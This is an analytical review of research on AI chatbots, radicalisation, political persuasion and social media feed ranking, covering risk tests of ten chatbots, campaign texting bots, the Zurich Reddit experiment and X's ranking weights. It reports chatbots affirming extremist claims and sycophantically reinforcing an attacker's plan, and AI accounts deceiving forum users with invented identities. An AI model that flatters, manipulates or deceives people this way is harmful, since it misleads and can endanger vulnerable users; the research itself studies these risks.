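Outside experiments, few people will encounter a chatbot instructed to convert them. Dukić and colleagues tested ten widely available systems without giving them such instructions. Nine were mainstream, and the tenth was Arya, from Gab, a fringe social network that far-right extremists use. Two analysts posed as users who were curious about extremist ideas, already convinced of them, or thinking about acting on them. They held 180 conversations of ten prompts each, covering antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and scored each of the 1,800 answers from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

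| System | Average risk | Answers scored 4 or higher, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Arya | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (through Meta AI) | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 |

The mainstream systems gave 54 high-risk answers out of 1,620, or one in 30. Nomi, Replika and Character.ai, which companies market as companions, produced 33 of them. The most common problem in high-risk answers was support for a conspiracy theory. No system encouraged violence, and even Arya recommended legal methods.

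The average score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. About half of that increase came from Nomi and Replika. In some conversations, Nomi began by rejecting extremist claims and ended by repeating them. Claude's score did not rise, and Claude was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation down. The analysts could choose their own follow-up questions and pressed harder where a model had started to give way, so the rise partly reflects their persistence, which a determined user might match but a merely curious one probably wouldn't.

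None of this shows that a chatbot radicalised anyone, because the "users" were researchers whose beliefs were never in question. A score of 4 means an analyst judged that an answer could move somebody closer to harm. The one-in-30 rate applies only to conversations in which the user keeps raising extremist themes, and few real conversations touch on politics.

Arya's results are alarming as a description of the product, but people who seek out Gab's chatbot probably already share much of its outlook. Measuring what it adds would require comparing its users with similar people who spend the same time on Gab itself, where other members can supply the same ideas. Dukić and colleagues have an answer to this. Their institute's earlier work found that one-to-one conversations matter more in radicalisation than general exposure to extremist content, and in a private chat nobody else is there to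 object. This is good reason to worry about long conversations with companion chatbots, though the earlier work was published in 2018, before people had such conversations with language models.

About a fifth of the mainstream systems' answers accepted the user's view without challenging it. But in experiments on real people, Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts hardened attitudes more than flattery did. A chatbot that only expresses sympathy may therefore do less damage than one that makes a detailed case for the conspiracy, even if both answers look bad in a transcript.

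Users may encounter radicalising content without raising an extremist theme. *Large Language Models May Promote Radicalization via Exposure to Extremist Content* describes 896 tests in which researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini to summarise fairly harmless material about "tradwives", an online community that celebrates traditional roles for wives. Some answers exposed the user to potentially radicalising content and communities. The risk was greatest when the prompt involved role-play or when the model drew on retrieved documents.

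The European Commission's *LLMs Promote Radicalization via Engagement with Extremist Content and Communities* (2026), a page about a conference talk on the study, omits the "may" from the study's title. That caution was warranted because these tests also measured only what the models wrote. A summary that mentions links between tradwives and the far right could lead a reader to the far right or warn them off it. The useful comparison would be with a search engine or a video site, where somebody curious about tradwives would otherwise look and might find the same connections.

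### How extremist groups use AI

Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes what a German monitoring team saw on Instagram in the second quarter of the year. A far-right account with 24,000 followers posted idealised pictures of white families and threatening ones of migrants. An Islamist account with about 1,600 followers, one of several that appeared after the government banned a related group, published dramatic animated videos. A conspiracist account with more than 410,000 followers used what looked like an AI-made diagram to make its theory seem scientific.

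In these examples, AI mainly supplied pictures and video, whereas most research on persuasion concerns text. Professional-looking images can make a handful of activists look like a large movement, and several of the videos showed crowds of resisters who don't exist. This is a visual version of the fake majority that Schroeder and colleagues fear. But the monitors chose accounts that illustrate the practice and did not measure its effect on viewers. Follower counts don't measure that effect either, because people may have followed the accounts for other reasons.

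Baele lists many other uses, including harassment, blackmail and translation. Supporters of Islamic State have used AI to transcribe and translate Arabic statements, which lets a group reach new audiences without finding volunteer translators. This may help a group more than extra posts in a language it already uses. Even so, Baele calls extremists' use of AI "sporadic and disjointed" and says they have yet to build it into a coherent strategy. So far, AI seems to have improved the propaganda of existing groups more than it has changed how they recruit.

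### Attackers who used chatbots

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers will have chat histories whether or not the chatbots influenced them. If half the young men in a country use chatbots, about half of its young male attackers should too, even if chatbots have no effect. An individual case is informative only if the conversations contain evidence about how the person came to act.

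The strongest case for influence is Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor on Christmas Day 2021. Dukić and colleagues report that he had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika and believed she was an angelic being guiding his destiny. The chatbot never explicitly advocated terrorism, but it affirmed what he told it. In their account, his private fantasy grew into a belief that the killing would be moral during those conversations.

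Replika gave Chail a companion that was always available and almost always agreed with him. Without it, he might have found encouragement elsewhere or kept the fantasy to himself. But he took the chatbot for an angel, so he was also having trouble telling what was real, and he might have formed a similar delusion about something else. The case is better evidence that an agreeable chatbot can reinforce a disturbed person's plan than that it can give an ordinary user an extremist ideology. It also involved a commercial companion app rather than a chatbot made by a propagandist. In a report on 2023 cited by Dukić and colleagues, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation considered mainstream models potentially more dangerous than chatbots purpose-built by terrorists.

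According to Dukić and colleagues, people already contemplating violence used AI to explore plans or targets in two other attacks: a mass stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Without a chatbot, they could have used search engines and online manuals, perhaps more slowly or with less success. The cases are therefore relevant to whether AI makes attackers more dangerous, but they offer little evidence that it created the wish to attack.

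The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 raises the possibility that chatbot use could also help identify attackers in advance. Months earlier, OpenAI had blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account for furthering violent activities, but it did not alert the police, and the attacker remained free to use other models. The attacker might well have had the same intentions without ChatGPT, but OpenAI would not have seen any sign of them. If the company had told the police what it saw, they would at least have had a chance to intervene.

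## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to real campaigns and platforms?

In nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Campaigns and extremist groups have to win people's attention first, which is often the expensive part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025; later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*) estimated the cost of both getting attention and changing minds.

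### What a persuaded voter costs

The estimate starts with the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which political consultants told the researchers was about $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election. If each view raises support by 0.05 percentage points, persuading one voter takes 2,000 views, which cost $100.

The researchers estimated the cost of a chatbot conversation by buying ads from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents, bringing the total to $3.68 per conversation. If each conversation raises support by five percentage points, persuading one voter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74.

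Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost of a conversation to $2.64, or $53 per persuaded voter. Recruiting through the survey company Prolific cost $2.39 a conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

Computing makes up only 1.4 per cent of the $3.68, so a free model would cut the $74 cost of persuading one voter by only $1. A more persuasive model would save more. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, run in August 2025, newer models initially raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 points, compared with about 13 for the older model. If the same proportion of the effect lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to about $47.

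The table shows how the cost depends on the effect that remains when people vote.

| Remaining effect | Meta, unpaid | Meta, paid $1 | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points (no fading) | $28 | $20 | $18 |
| 5 points (the researchers' assumption) | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| 2.5 points | $147 | $106 | $96 |
| 1.5 points | $245 | $176 | $159 |

The older model's effect had shrunk to those five points after five weeks. If it shrank by the same proportion over the next five weeks, fewer than two points would remain, and recruiting unpaid participants through Meta would cost about $190 per persuaded voter. A campaign would therefore do better to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

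The "persuaded voters" in these figures came to support lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and changing someone's opinion on that is easier than changing their vote. The bottom row is closer to the effect Lin and colleagues found on intended votes in the 2024 presidential race, which they measured immediately after the conversation.

### An uneven comparison

In the earlier experiment behind these figures, a video of a teacher was as persuasive as the chatbot, both immediately and after five weeks. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain outside a survey, where nobody has told viewers to pay attention. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The researchers used the lowest figure for the video, which cut its effect from five points to 0.05, but assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect.

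If the video kept 14 per cent of its effect, the median estimate, it would move opinion by 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, about a tenth of the chatbot's $74. The chatbot would cost $526 per persuaded voter if it also kept only 14 per cent of its effect.

It is fair to treat chatbots and advertisements somewhat differently, because a person typing replies to a chatbot is paying attention, while somebody waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants may have trusted the AI more because they met it in a scientific study. An unpaid Meta conversation is cheaper than the $100 advertisement only if its effect is at least 74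 per cent of that measured in the survey. So the estimate doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertising, although it shows that recruitment accounts for most of the chatbots' cost.

Many of the Meta conversations were also very short. Only 73 of the 102 paid recruits sent more than one message, whereas the median participant in the survey experiment took four turns. Counting only those 73 conversations raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

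Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbot persuasion is harder to scale up than advertising. That is true on Prolific, which has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot could persuade about 5,500 voters there. It is less clear on Meta, where about 0.9 per cent of the people who saw the paid invitation sent the chatbot at least two messages. If each conversation moved opinion by five points, showing the invitation to 100,000 people would persuade about 44 of them, while showing the video to the same number would persuade 50. Showing the invitation to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000, while a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. But a university placed the Meta invitations, and a political campaign would probably get fewer replies.

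### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used chatbots to text with voters in the 2026 American midterm elections, which tested whether voters would talk to one. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a person writes the first text and an AI takes over if the voter replies. Vector Political, which runs such chatbots, said in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.

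The company also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. For 2.5 million texts, that would mean between 12,500 and 50,000 long exchanges, so the company is probably counting only these in its 25,000 conversations. Its rate of 1 per cent is close to the 0.9 per cent that the researchers achieved on Meta. Assuming a price of three cents each, the texts would cost $75,000, or $3 per conversation. Real campaigns may therefore pay about as much to start a conversation as the researchers did.

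Use of these chatbots started small but is growing. Another supplier, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used chatbots to reach more voters, although he told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI". Some campaigns use the chatbots mainly to record voters' concerns, while others also try to change minds.

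The companies' figures count replies, which aren't evidence of persuasion. No published experiment from the midterms appears to compare voters who received AI texts with similar voters who didn't. A campaign could easily run one by choosing at random whom to text, but NPR reports that campaigns are reluctant to reveal that they use the technology, partly because they don't know how the public will react.

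*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* found low acceptance of AI outreach, which suggests that the public will dislike it. But participants only imagined that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them, and their answers may not predict whether they would reply to a real message. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a chatbot in the first message. If disclosure halved the number of conversations, the cost of each would double, from $3 to $6 in the example above.

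A campaign's chatbot may also say things that the candidate doesn't believe. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, told NPR that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things". A screenshot of a candidate's chatbot endorsing violence could reach far more people than the original conversation.

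### Why sceptics doubt mass persuasion

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that a flood of AI misinformation would matter only if AI helped produce misinformation more than it helped produce reliable information, people saw the misinformation, and it persuaded them. They see limited attention as the main obstacle, because voters already receive more political messages than they can read.

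Even messages that people see seldom change votes. Simon and Altay cite a review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, including nine of their own. The review's best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in American general elections was zero. Kalla also worked on the cost estimate, which may help explain why he and his co-authors were so pessimistic about video advertising.

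Repetition doesn't seem to help much. In another study that Simon and Altay cite, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and had only small effects on turnout. In a third, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

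Simon and Altay also doubt that a flood of AI text would confuse people who get their news from a few trusted outlets, because those outlets would lose their audience if competitors caught them using AI to mislead. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues similarly expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits, which for most people means consuming little political news. They see greater danger in governments that control AI development and build their preferred narratives into the models.

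The sceptics' evidence on attention is stronger than their evidence on what AI can do once it has someone's attention. *Don't Panic Yet*, published in July 2025, could cite research showing that chatbots were no more persuasive than the best existing messages. But the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 were more persuasive than a campaign video, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* AI also did better than skilled people. In one of that study's experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, although the canvassers had to type their appeals and may be more used to speaking.

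Getting people to do something tedious is harder. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised donations to the group behind a petition by an average of eight pence. When participants could raise more money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, those who had talked to the chatbot clicked only 2.3 more times than the comparison group. That effect depended partly on one petition about child poverty. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI's influence on behaviour more than the choice of persuasive technique does.

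Studies of general elections are also a poor guide to extremist recruitment. Voters in those elections usually know the parties well and hear from both sides. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence on subjects where people find little other information. An obscure conspiracy theory may be one such subject. An extremist group also needs far fewer converts than a political party. If a campaign aimed at 1.7 million people radicalised one in 100,000, it would gain 17 recruits, too few for any of these experiments to detect.

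But the group would still have to reach those people. Large platforms ban advertising by terrorist and hate groups, so an extremist recruiter can't simply buy conversations at $3.68 each. The low average effect in elections doesn't rule out rare but serious cases, nor does it show how common they are.

### Chatbots people already use

Campaigns don't need to recruit people who are already talking to the chatbot. If a conversation costs only the five cents of computing and moves opinion by five points, each persuaded voter costs $1. Only someone who controls the chatbot can get that price, such as the company that owns it, a government that can give the company orders or a hacker who takes over the system.

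Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics vary. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 per cent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), 21 per cent of voters under 35 said they would look to chatbots for election information, compared with 8 per cent of those over 65. Among the younger group, 69 per cent said they would rely on social media.

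NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned firm, that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week. If 10 per cent of roughly 260 million American adults asked such questions, each would average one question every 40 weeks. Either most of these users ask very rarely or the estimate is too low. If the estimate is right, a biased chatbot that moved 5 per cent of the people asking would persuade at most 32,500 people a week.

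That calculation uses an effect measured with chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade, whereas ordinary chatbots mostly answer questions. Experiments with chatbots designed to inform voters found little effect on how people vote. In one of them, *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or an ordinary digital guide to the November 2024 ballot proposals. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on which way they voted or whether they said they had voted.

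Macdonald (2026) reports a similar result from a test by the political scientist Semra Sevi, in which a chatbot improved people's understanding of issues but had little effect on party preference. Stanford University describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, in which those who used an AI voter guide reported less hostility towards the other party and a stronger intention to vote. So chatbots that people consult for information may reduce affective polarisation slightly, at least when their designers want them to be fair.

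These experiments don't rule out influence by a chatbot whose owner makes its answers slightly partisan. Users might not notice the slant, and they might see it for years. Nobody has measured the effect of such long exposure. A small bias could add up over time, or users could learn to discount it, as many people do with a partisan newspaper. Rival chatbots without the same bias would also limit the effect.

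### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Propagandists can also avoid paying for attention by joining discussions that people are already reading. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment changes someone's view, even slightly, that person can award it a public "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the forum's users or moderators.

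Some comments responded only to the original post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, gender, politics and other details, which a model had guessed from their Reddit history. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to a draft summary of the results, the generic comments earned deltas 17 per cent of the time, the personalised ones 18 per cent, and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent. Human commenters earned them about 3 per cent of the time. Personal details added very little, as Hackenburg and colleagues had found in their survey experiments.

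The users didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to give the answer researchers wanted. But people visit r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged, which makes them unusually willing to listen. The human rate is also a weak benchmark because it includes hasty replies, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people and machines to the same posts. A delta records a public concession, and nobody checked whether the person still held the new view a month later.

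Some of the AI's success may also have come from using false identities. Its accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. A claim of personal experience can make an argument more convincing, and readers had no way to check it. The experiment was a realistic test of what a propagandist could do, but it doesn't show that the AI's arguments were better than people's.

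The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. In April 2025 the moderators informed the forum, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. They objected that users had come to talk to other people and had never agreed to take part in research. They also said the team had switched from the arguments its ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

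The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that society needed to know how persuasive such comments could be. The last point has some merit, since propagandists won't ask for consent either. But it doesn't explain why they needed to invent a history of sexual assault, and they could have tested AI comments on volunteers who had agreed to some deception.

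Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The team then decided not to publish, so the draft summary is the only account of the results, and outsiders can't check the data. This experiment on real users in a real forum is the strongest field evidence on AI persuasion, but it never received the scrutiny that an ordinary survey experiment gets. It also provides little evidence about radicalisation, since the comments opposed whatever view a user had posted, whether moderate or extreme.

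### Warning readers about AI fakes

If people know that AI can produce convincing fakes, they may change where they get their news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. In one they had to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and in the other they had to identify where news photographs came from. They answered 28 per cent of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88 per cent of the photograph questions.

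The AI quiz increased readers' worry about misinformation by about a third of a standard deviation and slightly reduced their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet among readers whose activity the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site about 2.5 per cent more over the next three days. After five months, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers, which means about a third fewer cancellations.

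Campante and colleagues explain this by comparing the newspaper with its alternatives. Suppose a reader rates a newspaper's reliability at 90 out of 100 and a social media feed's at 50. After the quiz, the ratings fall to 88 and 40. The reader trusts the newspaper less, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 40 points to 48, so it has become more useful.

This supports Simon and Altay's prediction that a flood of AI content could increase demand for trusted sources. But about 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed to a respected newspaper, and the extra visits came mainly from heavy readers. People who distrust newspapers might turn to a favourite influencer instead, and those who already trust an extremist channel could become more loyal to it for the same reason.

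The effect on subscriptions is surprisingly large for a quiz that took about four minutes, so the experiment needs repeating elsewhere. A survey of a different sample a year later found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. The experiment also tested only the effect of warning a newspaper's readers about AI fakes by showing them that they can't recognise AI pictures. Seeing such pictures every day without a warning could have a quite different effect.

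## What do social media feeds reward?

An AI-written post competes for a place in people's feeds like any other post, unless someone pays to promote it. Twitter was the first large platform to publish the formula it uses to rank posts, a few months before it became X in July 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the formula as a standard one, of the kind most major platforms use.

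### From predictions to a ranked feed

When somebody opens X's "For You" feed, the system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model trained on users' past behaviour predicts how likely the person is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

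X published its feed's working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

Suppose two posts about a new cycle lane are competing for the top of someone's feed. One explains the plan, and the other calls its opponents parasites. The table scores both posts on likes and replies alone, first with the August 2026 reply weight and then with the weight of 13.5 that Twitter adopted in 2023, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The weight for a like was 0.5 in both years.

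| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 12% | 1.0% | **0.110** | 0.195 |
| Hostile | 4% | 1.6% | 0.100 | **0.236** |

Switching from the lower reply weight to the higher one moves the hostile post above the mild one, although the reader is no more likely to reply to either. The hostile post ranks first at any reply weight above about 6.7. The ranking score counts furious and grateful replies equally.

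Reports, by contrast, have a weight of −234, so a predicted 0.02 per cent chance that the reader will report the hostile post lowers its score by 0.047, enough to put it back below the mild post. But the model makes a separate prediction for each reader, and somebody who shares the author's contempt is unlikely to report the post. The penalty should therefore push hostile posts down mainly in the feeds of the people they insult.

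JOPR warns against reading the weights as exchange rates, as people did when they claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. The weights apply to predictions, and rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, the first weights Twitter published gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. A reply therefore had 54 times the weight of a like, compared with 27 times after the 2023 revision and ten times in August 2026. X seems to reward replies less than it used to, though some of the fall may only reflect changes in the predictions.

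The system then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score. This second adjustment limits a prolific account but not a person who spreads the same posts over many accounts.

X keeps changing these rules. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reported that X had begun checking for labels on posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to such posts don't count, but one switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be active yet. Mick also found an unused rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 per cent if they get more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this "negativity", which suggests its engineers see a high ratio of reposts to likes as a bad sign.

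Researchers can't tell from the published code which kinds of post do well, because that depends on what the model has learned from users' behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that releasing the trained model would violate users' privacy. A formula with no term for anger will still favour angry posts if people tend to reply to them, and researchers have to collect real feeds to find out whether it does.

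### Which posts gain reach

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each had come from.

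The tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The largest difference was in anger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. Participants also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

Users rated the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed as less worth seeing than those in the chronological one, although they liked the ranked feed slightly better overall. Milli and colleagues then made a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed.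 In Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius's model, the platform's AI hides opposing views, but here users' own choices would have hidden more of them than Twitter's ranking did. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, though, and half of those came from Twitter's ranking. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more to choose from.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds.

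| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The loss of news is the most striking change. The algorithm also promoted activists, showing both Democrats and other users more posts by activists on their own side. It promoted conservative content too, but both feeds still contained far more liberal content.

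The algorithm also favours posts that are already popular. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. Some of those likes must come from the recommendation itself, but the gap still suggests that an unknown account would find it hard to appear in the algorithmic feed.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This counts against the view that hostility increases a post's reach, but the finding was exploratory and came from posts that X's algorithm had already selected. If moderate posts have to be unusually appealing to get into the feed, those that do will perform well there, even if hostility helps posts in general. Still,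 there is firmer evidence that anger and partisanship help a post than that outright contempt for democracy or opponents does.

### Turning hostility up and down

Piccardi and colleagues' main experiment tested how hostile political posts affect readers. In summer 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and made up about a tenth of what participants saw. A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

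Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. Over the next week, the researchers moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more to others'. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed. Compared with those groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 0–100 feeling thermometer, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler. Both estimates are imprecise, and either effect could be close to zero.

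The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, while the second raised it by only 23 per cent. The added posts all matched the reader's politics, whereas the hidden ones came from both sides, so hostility from one's own side may do more to sour people's feelings. The margins of error are also wide, so the similarity between their effects could be a coincidence.

Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but a survey the day after the treatment ended found no lasting difference in emotions. The survey was too early to show how long the change in warmth lasted.

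Hiding hostile posts had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts. A platform might therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much business, although a larger experiment could still find a small loss.

### Seven weeks on X's algorithm

While that experiment used feeds designed by researchers, Gauthier and colleagues tested the one X actually used. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on their assigned feed. About 85 per cent said they mostly or always did.

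The results depended on which feed people had been using. Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these views.

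Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or party identification. The shift in policy views seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the algorithm moved the parties' supporters slightly further apart on policy without making them dislike each other more, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The lack of an effect on hostility is consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' findings, because they nearly eliminated hostile posts from some feeds, a much bigger change than most people would experience by switching between X's two settings.

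Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to people following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who hadn't. This convincingly explains why switching off the algorithm doesn't undo its effects. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how they react to unfamiliar opinions.

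### Division without ranking

Sceptics reply that social media would be divisive even if nobody ranked the posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simulated network of 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini, with profiles based on a large American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about the news, reposted one another and chose whom to follow.

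The network soon divided along party lines, and roughly 92 per cent of follows were between users on the same side. A tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg aren't quite right that this happened without a recommendation algorithm, because half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts by strangers, a simple form of engagement ranking. In a better test, they replaced those posts with strangers' newest ones. Attention became much less concentrated, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users sorted themselves by party as much as before, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. The researchers suggest that extreme posts may stand out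 more among ordinary ones.

In this simulation, ranking made a few users much more prominent, but the network split even without it. Ranking that favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning helped a little. Follows across party lines rose from about 8 to 13 per cent, and partisan users lost much of their advantage.

It is hard to know how far to trust the simulated users. ncase, a blogger, notes that language models are trained on text about polarised social media and may reproduce the behaviour it describes, though their training to be friendly could have the opposite effect. Antelmi and colleagues also found that giving models a political identity changes how they rate heated posts. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives some reason to trust the simulations. It simulated 13,835 users, and adding verified news to their feeds changed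 their behaviour in the same direction as in a comparable experiment with people. Moving news to a prominent position had a larger effect than adding more of it. But predicting whether people will engage with news is easier than predicting whom they will follow over thousands of steps.

Evidence from real sites is rougher. ncase notes that 4chan and Tumblr were hotbeds of extremism in the early 2010s without algorithmic feeds, and that Trump's Truth Social has a chronological feed. These examples show that extremism can thrive without algorithmic ranking. But people who already held strong views may have chosen those sites, so the examples don't show how much ranking adds to extremism elsewhere.

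Farrell and Shalizi (2024), in *Bias, Skew and Search Engines Suffice to Explain Online Toxicity*, give reasons why online toxicity might thrive. People look for material that supports what they already think, search engines help them find it, and a small minority posts far more than everyone else. In a hypothetical forum where 90 moderates each post once a week and ten hardliners each post 20 times, the hardliners would be a tenth of the members but write 200 of the 290 posts, or 69 per cent. A chronological feed would show posts in those same proportions.

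These causes could make online politics toxic on their own, and ranking could still make it worse. The chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues collected already reflected whom people followed and how often those accounts posted, but Twitter's ranked feed was angrier. Users also did not say they wanted the political tweets that ranking added. User demand may matter more on other platforms. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites. Farrell and Shalizi concede that nobody can cleanly separate the algorithms' effects from what users already wanted.

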